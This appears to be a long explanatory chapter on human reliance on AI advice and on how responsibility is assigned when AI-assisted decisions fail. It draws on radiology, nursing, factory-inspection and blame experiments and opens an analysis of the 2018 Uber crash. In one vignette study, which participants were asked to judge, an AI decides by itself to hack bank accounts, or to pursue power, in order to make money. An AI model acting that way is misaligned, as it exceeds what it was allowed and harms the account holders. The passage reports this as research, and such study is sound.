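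The person in the table follows the AI in half of the disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong, and would have done as well by tossing a coin. Someone else could reach the same 15% error rate by accepting all of the AI's wrong advice (8% of cases) and rejecting some of its correct advice (5%). The overall error rate does not distinguish these two people, although one rejects correct advice far more often than the other.

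The 13 points also depend on the person and the AI making errors independently. If both were wrong in 6% of cases, for example because they shared a false premise, only 9 points would be due to choosing the wrong adviser.

Choosing the wrong adviser caused those errors, but the choice was not necessarily a fault. A person who always followed the AI would be wrong in 10% of cases. In 2% the person's own judgment was also wrong, so the other 8% would count as over-reliance. Yet if nothing about a case indicates that the AI is wrong, always following it is the best anyone can do. So only 5 of the 13 points are clearly avoidable. Whether the other 8 are avoidable depends on what the person could have noticed.

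### Splitting a team's loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, base a method on this point. They compare the person with a rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often each is right in similar cases. They object to judging reliance by whether the AI's advice turned out to be right.

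To apply this to the example, suppose that some of the images are sharp and others are blurred. In every 100 cases the person and the AI disagree on 26. Sixteen of these are sharp, and the AI is right about all of them. Ten are blurred, and the person's first judgment is right about eight of them. The method needs four scores:

| Score | Whose it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *R*₀ | Someone who always follows the better adviser | 90% |
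| *R* | The rational decision-maker, who follows the AI on sharp images only | 96% |
| *R*ₘ | A rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the person did | 93% |
| *B* | The person | 85% |

The person followed the AI in 13 disagreements. A rational decision-maker with the same quota would spend all 13 on sharp images, and would be wrong about the other three sharp ones, two blurred ones and the two cases where both advisers are wrong. That gives 7% errors, or *R*ₘ = 93%. Guo and colleagues then define

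$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}.$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing by *R* − *R*₀ expresses both as multiples of what a rational decision-maker would gain from having two advisers, which is 6 points here. Before this division, the 13 points consist of 3 points of reliance loss, 8 of discrimination loss and 2 that nobody could have avoided. Persuading this person to trust the AI more could recover at most 5 of the 11 avoidable points, because someone who always followed it would still be wrong in 10% of cases. To recover the other 6, the person would have to learn that the AI does badly on blurred images.

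The framework also clarifies the term "over-reliance", which Guo and colleagues define by how often a person follows the AI overall when the two disagree. The person in the example follows it in 50% of disagreements when the best rate is 62%, and so under-relies, despite sometimes accepting wrong advice. This definition avoids contradictory conclusions about teams that do worse than their AI alone. Researchers often conclude from the team's performance that people should have relied on the AI more, but then often find that most errors came from accepting wrong advice and conclude that people relied on it too much.

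Guo and colleagues re-analysed three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had asked people to answer questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on it. The re-analysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their judgments. An experiment like that can't show whether people and AI work well together.

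The benchmark *R* is hard to estimate when every case is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated each observed case as if it were the whole pattern. Their rational decision-maker therefore in effect knew the answers, which set the benchmark higher than any person could reach. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together.

### The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues

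Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, applied a similar idea to chest X-rays. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, 227 professional radiologists read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The researchers recruited most of the radiologists through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals.

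The AI was CheXpert, a program trained on 224,316 chest X-rays that gives a probability for each of several findings. Its only input is the image. Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The experiment therefore had four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the history, and the X-ray with both. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate the AI had been in earlier research and looked at fifty examples of its output.

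The researchers used three designs, because each has a weakness that another avoids:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | Each patient once, with 15 patients in each condition |
| 33 | 60 | Each patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings |
| 35 | 50 | Each patient first without the AI and then with it |

For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to report how likely it was and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. To judge these answers, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists at another hospital and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. The specialists could be wrong, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the panel. The results held under several other definitions of the right answer, including one that used only cases where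 the panel was clear.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have beaten 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI's readings lacked, so collaboration could have improved accuracy.

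The AI's predictions did not significantly change the radiologists' accuracy, and the radiologists took about 4% longer with them. They clearly paid attention to the predictions, which reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. The clinical history did help, reducing their average distance from the panel's verdict by 4.0%.

The average effect was near zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when its predicted probability of a finding was very low, and worse when that probability was in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they had been unsure beforehand, and worse when they had already been confident that nothing was there. A rational decision-maker who understood the AI would not do worse in any of these groups, because they could ignore uninformative predictions, so bad advice alone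 can't explain why the radiologists sometimes did worse.

### The Bayesian benchmark and the two errors

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, the researchers compared them with someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let *q* be the radiologist's probability for a finding without the AI and *p* the probability with it. The model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\log(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction}) + d\,\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

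The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. For a Bayesian with correct beliefs, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the likelihood ratio takes into account what the radiologist has already seen. The researchers estimated the benchmark from the two designs in which radiologists read the same X-ray with and without the AI. In effect, they looked at how often the panel found something for given values of a radiologist's own reading and the AI's prediction.

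The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. They define its opposite, *automation bias*, as *b* being greater than *d*, though the term usually means a tendency to follow automated advice too readily.

The radiologists' other error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. In an invented example, 10% of patients have a finding, the radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance that this patient has it, and the AI's estimate is 30%. In past cases with this pair of readings, 45% of patients had the finding, so the radiologist should lower the estimate from 60% to 45%. A radiologist who treated the two readings as independent would instead raise it to about 85%, because both are above 10% and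 each would count as separate evidence of the finding.

But 30% is three times the usual rate. Taken by itself, the AI's prediction is evidence that the finding is present, with a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{0.3/0.7}{0.1/0.9} \approx 3.9.$$

A radiologist who gives both readings full weight and ignores the overlap would go up from 60% to 85%. With the weights the researchers estimated, the radiologist would go up only to 67%, which is still the wrong direction but a smaller error. In a case like this, giving the AI too little weight limits the damage from ignoring the overlap, and telling radiologists to trust the AI more would make their readings worse.

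Ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments. In these cases, the AI's predictions increased the average distance from the panel's verdict by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a Bayesian would have reduced it by 0.085. Underweighting alone could not produce this pattern, because someone who moves too little still moves in the right direction. The model in which radiologists make both errors also fitted the data much better overall, with a misfit score of 3, compared with 29 and 32 for two models in which they allow for the overlap.

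The evidence for the two errors is less direct than the evidence for the average effect. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis, and they inferred the errors from which model fitted best. In one rejected model, the weight on the AI was 0.53, still well below the weight on the radiologist's own reading. Radiologists also differed, and 48% improved with the AI.

I would not be right to conclude that the radiologists deserved blame.

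None of the radiologists could have worked out from the percentage alone how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own, and nothing else on the screen showed it.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated whether the AI, a radiologist or both should read each X-ray, given how radiologists behave. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

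### What later studies found

The 2023 abstract said AI predictions did not "uniformly" improve quality, and the current one says they did not improve performance on average. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same 227 radiologists on 15 findings instead of two and scored each answer as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, so the average benefit is small on this measure too.

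Martin also found that, at the same level of calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy), less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, and that at the same level of accuracy, better calibrated ones did. The calibration result makes sense if using advice well requires knowing when one is likely to be wrong. But it is fragile, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance if each radiologist counts equally.

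In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested whether the Bayesian-style formula is the right description. They showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21, before and after an AI said "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". The AI was right 76% of the time, and the participants' first judgments were right 61% of the time. Fitting the formula to these data again indicated that people underweight AI advice.

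But a simpler rule described the average responses much better. People who already lean the AI's way don't move, and people who lean the other way move part of the distance to 50%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a person is over 21, and whom the AI contradicts, ends up at about

$$0.44 \times 10\% + 0.56 \times 50\% \approx 32\%.$$

This rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's responses, compared with 42% for the Bayesian-style formula. Still, the formula was the best of three models for 38% of individuals. Telling participants how accurate the AI was made little difference. Kovach and colleagues found hints of a similar pattern in the radiologists' data. If they are right, "underweighting" only roughly describes behavior that varies with how strongly the advice contradicts the person's own judgment.

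In the example, a person who moves from 10% to 32% has also taken the advice seriously, but the reliance table would count the advice as rejected because the person still answers "under 21".

Experience may also matter. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Agreement rates don't show which, because over-reliance and correct reliance both increase agreement.

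### Nurses with good and misleading predictions

People in other settings give AI too much weight, unlike the radiologists in the 2023 experiment, who gave it too little. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients remotely and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

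All participants saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's percentage prediction of an emergency, its annotations of the relevant data, both, or neither. Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI's predictions were most wrong, performance got worse by over 100%.

Unaided participants did much better on the same task than those who saw the AI's misleading prediction, so the prediction caused the drop in performance. But those participants' use of the prediction was also a cause, because the evidence against it was on the screen. Annotations that did not support the prediction had very little influence. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said it overwhelmed everything else.

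The Ohio result looks like automation bias, while the radiologists showed automation neglect. The studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. Most of the participants in Ohio were undergraduates, and the radiologists were professionals who saw a number for each finding instead of a red bar. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists also followed wrong suggestions, after ten correct ones in a row. People's reliance on AI seems to depend on the setting, so an investigator should not assume either bias without evidence from the setting where the error happened.

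Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that developers should test people and AI together, on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, they warn that average gains can hide rare but severe failures. For example, if an AI improved performance by 55% in nine cases out of ten and reduced it by 100% in the tenth, the average gain would still be about 40%. A hospital that looked only at the average would approve the system, and would probably blame the nurse when the tenth case went wrong.

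### How asking for a first judgment changes the decision

The reliance table requires a first judgment, but asking for one can change what the person does next. People may defend an answer they have already given, or they may have studied the case more closely than if they had seen the AI's answer from the start.

In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, Fogliato and colleagues had asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others first made their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. On Guo and colleagues' measures, people who judged first followed the AI at closer to the best rate, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. Experiments in which people judge first may therefore underestimate how poorly people rely on AI in workplaces that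 show its answer immediately.

Agarwal and colleagues' three designs handle the problem differently. When radiologists see each patient only once, no earlier answer can influence them, but nobody can place an individual decision in the table. When they read the same patient's X-rays twice, two weeks apart, researchers can compare the two answers, and the radiologist has probably forgotten the first reading by the second. But radiologists are not perfectly consistent. If a radiologist changed 10% of answers on the second reading for no particular reason, 10% of the correct first judgments followed by wrong AI advice would look like over-reliance, even if the radiologist had ignored the AI. The researchers allowed for this noise in their model by using other radiologists' readings of the same X-rays.

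The AI's average effect was similar in all three designs, and later readings did not shift towards its earlier predictions, so the way of collecting first judgments probably did not distort the main result. Collecting them is a bigger problem for a clinic investigating a single missed cancer. If the clinic starts hiding the AI's result until radiologists have recorded their own reading, it will get the unaided readings it lacked, but only from radiologists who now work differently from the one who missed the cancer.

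## Experiments on whom people blame

After an AI-assisted decision goes wrong, managers, colleagues and the public judge who was responsible. Showing that such a judgment is mistaken requires an independent standard. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University have proposed one that measures how much a person adds to a decision beyond what the automation's output already determines. People who use an automated aid can tell fairly well when they contribute more or less by this standard. Onlookers often hold them more responsible than the standard would justify, although it measures something narrower than blame.

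### A measure of the person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that de Kleer and Williams used to choose where to put the probe. Let *Y* be the automation's output and *X* the person's action. The person's share of responsibility is

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(Y)}{H(X)},$$

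where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone knows the output, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the person always follows the automation, the share is 0. If the person ignores it, the share is 1.

Suppose that an AI flags half of the scans in a test set. A radiologist recalls 90% of the women it flags and 10% of the others. Overall the radiologist recalls half of the women, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. Once we know the AI's result, the remaining uncertainty is

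$$H(X \mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

The radiologist's share is therefore 47%, even though they agree with the AI in 90% of cases. If they agreed in 99% of cases, their share would be 8%.

This is an average over many cases, so unlike the formal degrees of responsibility, it can't be calculated for one missed cancer. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone is right. A radiologist who tossed a coin would have a share of 100%, while one who always did the opposite of what the AI advised would have a share of 0%, because the AI's output would still predict every action. A person with a low share can still be a cause of an error. If a radiologist always follows the AI and both miss a cancer, a recall by the radiologist would still have prevented the miss.

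Douer and Meyer also calculate the share that a fully rational person would have. This depends mainly on *sensitivity*, which is how well the person and the automation can each tell two kinds of item apart. Their example is a weapon system that classifies targets and lets a human authorise or abort each attack. If the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the human's share falls below 20%, even though the human has the final word on every attack. The share rises if the human and the system's designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is, because the human has a reason to overrule accurate advice. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has much influence.

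### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared this ideal with what people do. Sixty students played factory inspectors and judged whether each item, shown as a rectangle, was defective. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped. An alert system also classified each item with a red or green light.

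The researchers changed the overlap to make the task easy for half of the students and hard for the rest. Each student worked through 100 items with a more accurate alert system and 100 with a less accurate one. The researchers calculated the measured share from the students' choices, and the students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Inspector's accuracy alone | System's accuracy | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
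|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| About 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| About 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| About 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The measured share was close to the theoretical one except when a weak inspector used an accurate system. These inspectors contributed 46% instead of the theoretical 12%, and they would have made better decisions by always following the light. A second experiment with 30 students measured a similar share (43%). It also included an equally sensitive system set to flag items so readily that it flagged 65% of the intact ones. With this system, the theoretical share rose to 73% and the measured share to 85%. The students noticed the difference, rating their contribution at 4.2 instead of 2.3.

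Across the six combinations, the measured shares correlated at 0.98 with the theoretical shares and at 0.94 with the felt contributions. These correlations compare six averages, so they are weak evidence about individuals. They also can't show whether people overestimate their contribution, because a rating of 2.5 doesn't correspond to a known percentage. In the researchers' analysis, felt contribution depended more on how good the students thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed.

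The students also rated the statement that a human who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak inspectors with the accurate system rated it 4.3, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of ratings and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. But the questions were different, and someone can consistently believe that an inspector contributes little and is still responsible for the result.

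### The dairy control room

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor on each of 30 milk tanks alerts the control room when the tank is empty, and an operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

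The tanks produce about 144 genuine alerts a day, so only one alert in roughly 3,900 is false. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty nine times out of ten. Suppose that an alert arrives and the operator thinks that the tank is still full. The chance that it really is full is only about 0.2%. The expected costs, in shekels, are

$$\text{flush: } 0.00225 \times 5{,}040 \approx 11, \qquad \text{go and check: } 0.99775 \times 750 \approx 748.$$

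The operator should therefore always obey the alert, and the theoretical share is zero.

Five employees then judged three invented incidents. In the first, an operator obeyed a false alert and 2,000 litres of milk went to waste. The shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The real control-room operator thought the fictional one had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The real shift supervisor considered the operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker gave similar answers. In the second incident, the loss was smaller and the alert more plausible, and the supervisor and the two managers assigned only partial responsibility.

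In the third, the operator suspects a false alert, goes to check and finds the tank empty, which delays production by 15 minutes. Most of the five approved of the check, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the delay, so these three would have held the operator responsible with or without the check.

The supervisor argued that the operator in the first incident should have called him. The objection has some force, because a tank of milk lasts about four hours and one filled half an hour ago was unlikely to be empty. But this alert looked no different from the others. Calling about every alert would take about 3,900 calls to prevent one average loss of 5,040 shekels, which is worthwhile only if each call costs less than about 1.3 shekels. The fault may lie with the design of the control room, since a screen showing when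 each tank was last filled would have let the operator recognize the false alert at almost no cost.

Douer and colleagues call the five answers anecdotal, and the operator had an interest in a lenient verdict. The managers may also have meant something other than the share the formula measures. Pressing the button caused the loss, and choosing the right response was the operator's job. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* notes that such judgments can reflect a person's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent an error as well as their causal contribution. The cost calculation shows that the operator made a reasonable choice, which is a better defence against blame than the formula's result of zero.

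*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022) tested whether onlookers judge responsibility differently from users. Sixty students worked in pairs, with one doing the hard version of the inspection task while the other sat behind and watched. With the accurate system, inspectors rated their own contribution at 2.5 and observers rated it at 3.1. With the less accurate system, the ratings were 4.5 and 4.2. Observers did not assign inspectors more responsibility overall, but their ratings differed less between the two systems. They rated the inspector's contribution higher than the inspectors did only when the automation was good, as it was in the dairy. Inspectors were biased against the less accurate system, which they rated as worse than themselves when it was equally good.

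### A naval game with two advisers

A person with two AI advisers also has to work out which of them gave the bad advice. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Thirty people took part, but the researchers excluded three who had played a version with identical scenarios and one who had used the interface incorrectly. The remaining 26 were all video-game players aged 18 to 39.

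Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending one carrier and attacking the enemy's. Every minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI recommended how many aircraft to send on defense and another recommended how many to send on attack. The player then had 30 seconds to decide. Aircraft stayed active for at most two minutes after launch, but enemy aircraft kept flying until destroyed. A player who launched everything early could therefore do well at first and lose the carrier later. The screen showed a running score, but not which earlier decision had caused a loss.

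Everyone played six games. Parakh and Feigh gave each game one of six labels:

- mostly attack
- balanced, with late and gradual defence
- balanced, with mixed timing of defence
- balanced, with immediate defence by several aircraft at once
- mostly defence
- erratic, such as launching defenders when no enemy was near

They also labelled the attack in each balanced game as early or late.

Players scored best when they defended late and gradually. The defence adviser in effect recommended defending immediately with several aircraft at once, so players did better if they overruled it. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, but according to Parakh and Feigh, the timing of the attack mattered much less. By their account, a player who followed both advisers and lost should have changed the defence.

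Players often changed the attack instead. After a game with a final score of zero, many who kept the same pattern of defence switched from an early attack to a late one. After a good game, they were more likely to keep their timing. Heavy losses also made players more defensive overall than large wins did (*p* = 0.043), although the difference was not significant with milder thresholds (*p* = 0.135). Parakh and Feigh conclude that players misjudged which decisions, and which adviser, had caused their losses, but do not report how often players corrected the wrong thing overall.

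Their own regressions cast doubt on the premise that attack timing mattered little. The regressions are meant to show how often players switched, but the counts behind them seem to include cases where the player changed nothing. The 26 players produced 130 pairs of consecutive games, and the published standard errors imply that the main regression covers about 122 of them, although many players kept the same strategy. In a regression of this kind, a group's standard error is one divided by the square root of its count, so an error of 0.25 means 16 cases. The same calculation gives these counts for the first game of each pair in which the player's defence stayed balanced:

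| | Bad score | Good score |
|---|---|---|
| Early attack | 16 | 8 |
| Late attack | 6 | 17 |

Two-thirds of the early attacks came with a bad score, compared with about a quarter of the late ones. Players who switched to a late attack may therefore have been correcting something that affected their scores. The counts don't prove that attacking late helped, because a game's difficulty could have affected both the timing and the score, and each player contributed several games.

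Even if attack timing made no difference, a change in behaviour would be weak evidence of blame. Both tasks used the same five aircraft, so delaying the attack left more for defence, and Parakh and Feigh suggest that players may have considered this. Difficulty also changed between games, and the poorly trained advisers appeared only in the easy ones, so players had other reasons to change strategy. After each game, the researchers asked players whether either adviser had made a wrong suggestion. Those answers would show more directly whom the players blamed, but the paper does not analyse them.

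Parakh and Feigh acknowledge another problem with their standard for a wrong correction. They identified the best strategy from the scores in these games without proving that it was best. They also compared players with the moves the AI made when it played alone. Once a player departed from those moves, the game and the advice changed, so many players never faced the decisions on which the researchers judged them.

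### Users, AI systems and developers

Most research on blame uses vignettes, which are short invented stories. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, British and American participants read about a user, an AI and a theft from hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI decides to hack. The researchers then swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. The table gives the average blame on a scale of 0 to 100.

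| What the party did | Blame if it was the AI | Blame if it was the human |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to make money by hacking | 57 | 87 |
| Hacked on instruction | 47 | 87 |
| Told the other to make money, without saying how | 26 | 50 |
| Decided to hack | 74 | 94 |

Humans received 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI for the same conduct. The researchers recruited separate groups for the original and swapped stories, so differences between the groups may account for some of this gap. In another version, the AI also set the goal itself, to gain power. Participants blamed it no more for this (73) than for choosing only the means (74).

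The counterfactual test does not explain these ratings. When the user ordered the hack, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, but they blamed the user far more. The researchers suggest this is because participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. This is an interpretation, because the experiments did not vary the AI's freedom to refuse separately from its other contributions.

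People's causal ratings of one party also depend on which other parties are in the story. Some participants read that the developer had skipped safety tests, or had released the AI despite tests showing that it could attack banks. They rated the developer as highly causal, and they rated the user as less causal than did participants who had read nothing about a developer. The two groups' ratings of the AI barely differed. In another study, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The causal rating of a user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user did the same thing. Participants could give every party 100, so rating one party higher did not require rating another lower.

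In three vignette studies with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*) found that participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and that the effect did not differ between humans and machines. This is compatible with the role-swap result, though it appears to contradict it, because breaking the norm added about the same amount of blame for each, but humans started from a higher level. When the instruction was innocent, a human hacker received 44 points more blame than a human instructor (94 against 50), and an AI hacker received 48 more than an AI instructor (74 against 26). The hacker also acted last in these stories, which may account for part of the increase.

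### Drivers, surgeons and hospitals

Vignette experiments from 2020 had found a similar pattern. Participants read about a car, driven jointly by a human and a machine, that had killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the human driver, although they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. This is better evidence of a bias than the dairy study, because participants' blame conflicted with their own view of what the driver could do, whereas in the dairy study it conflicted only with the researchers' calculation. Still, participants may have thought the driver accepted responsibility by choosing to use the automation.

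Other comparisons of humans and machines have produced conflicting results. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an automated vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it. Expectations may explain part of the conflict. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *Who Is Responsible When Human-AI Collaboration Fails?*, found that people who believed more strongly in perfect automation blamed the AI more for an error and the human analyst less. This finding is tentative because the study had only 48 participants.

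People may also blame hospitals if the questionnaire offers that option. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* reports whom people held responsible when robotic surgery harmed a patient. When the surgeon made the decisions, 49% of answers named the surgeon. When the robot carried out the surgeon's plan and malfunctioned, 63% named the manufacturer. When the robot made most or all of the decisions, 40% still named the surgeon, 25% the manufacturer and 21% the hospital.

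The middle case was also the one with a technical malfunction, so these figures don't establish a steady effect of autonomy. The 21% is the share of answers that named the hospital, not the share of blame assigned to it. The bank and car stories did not offer an employer or hospital to blame, so their results don't show whether people would have chosen one.

### Vignettes, live tasks and observers

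In the laboratory, people's ratings of responsibility closely followed their measured contributions, but in the dairy and car studies, people assigned a great deal of responsibility to someone who could have done little. This may be because the laboratory used live tasks and the other studies used vignettes, though the studies also asked about different things. Laboratory participants rated a contribution over 100 decisions, most of which turned out well, whereas vignette readers judged one decision that had ended in harm. Knowing about the harm could by itself have increased the blame.

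Being an observer seems to explain much less. When students watched each other work, the observers' average ratings of the inspector's contribution were within 0.6 points, on a seven-point scale, of the inspectors' own. The readers of the bank stories, who were all observers, blamed the AI more than the user whenever the AI had decided to commit the crime. The type of automation may matter too, since the dairy's sensor only reported a fact, while the AI in the bank stories made a choice.

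Researchers could separate these explanations by having users and observers judge the same single error after a live task, while other people judge it from a written account. None of these studies did so.

### Telling physicians who is responsible

A rule about responsibility can also change the decision itself if people know the rule beforehand. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested this with licensed physicians between December 2025 and January 2026. They excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96 in four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, then saw a diagnosis from GPT-5.2 and could revise their own if the two differed.

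One group had full responsibility for the result, and another shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third had "dynamic" responsibility, with reminders about accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no rule about responsibility.

| Responsibility rule | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 59% | 0.15 |
| Full | 60% | 0.19 |
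| Equal | 50% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 72% | 0.04 |

Making physicians fully responsible did not improve their accuracy. Equal responsibility may have reduced it, although the difference from the control group was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07). Equal responsibility also clearly made physicians' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Dynamic responsibility improved both their accuracy and the reliability of their confidence as a guide.

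The four groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the differences came from how the physicians used the advice. The equal and dynamic groups both revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, but only the dynamic group's accuracy improved. The equal and dynamic groups probably differed in which advice they accepted.

Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility equally made physicians less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The physicians also knew the cases were simulated and no patient could be harmed. The dynamic rule combined a statement about responsibility with a prompt at the moment of disagreement, and no group received the prompt alone. The improvement may therefore have come from the prompt making physicians stop and check.

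## Root-cause analysis of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The car recorded what its software and operator did, timed to fractions of a second, so the evidence is far better than for the missed cancer. People who accept this evidence still disagree about the *root cause*, the cause from which they think the accident began. Much of the disagreement arises because they start with different questions and stop asking at different points.

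### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to prevent others, and does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), combines the software's log with video from a camera that faced Vasquez. The car was a Volvo XC90 travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

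| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | – | – | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | |
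| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounds, and software plans a gradual slowdown |
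| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. Herzberg's earlier positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane. Without them, the software predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the adjacent lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would.

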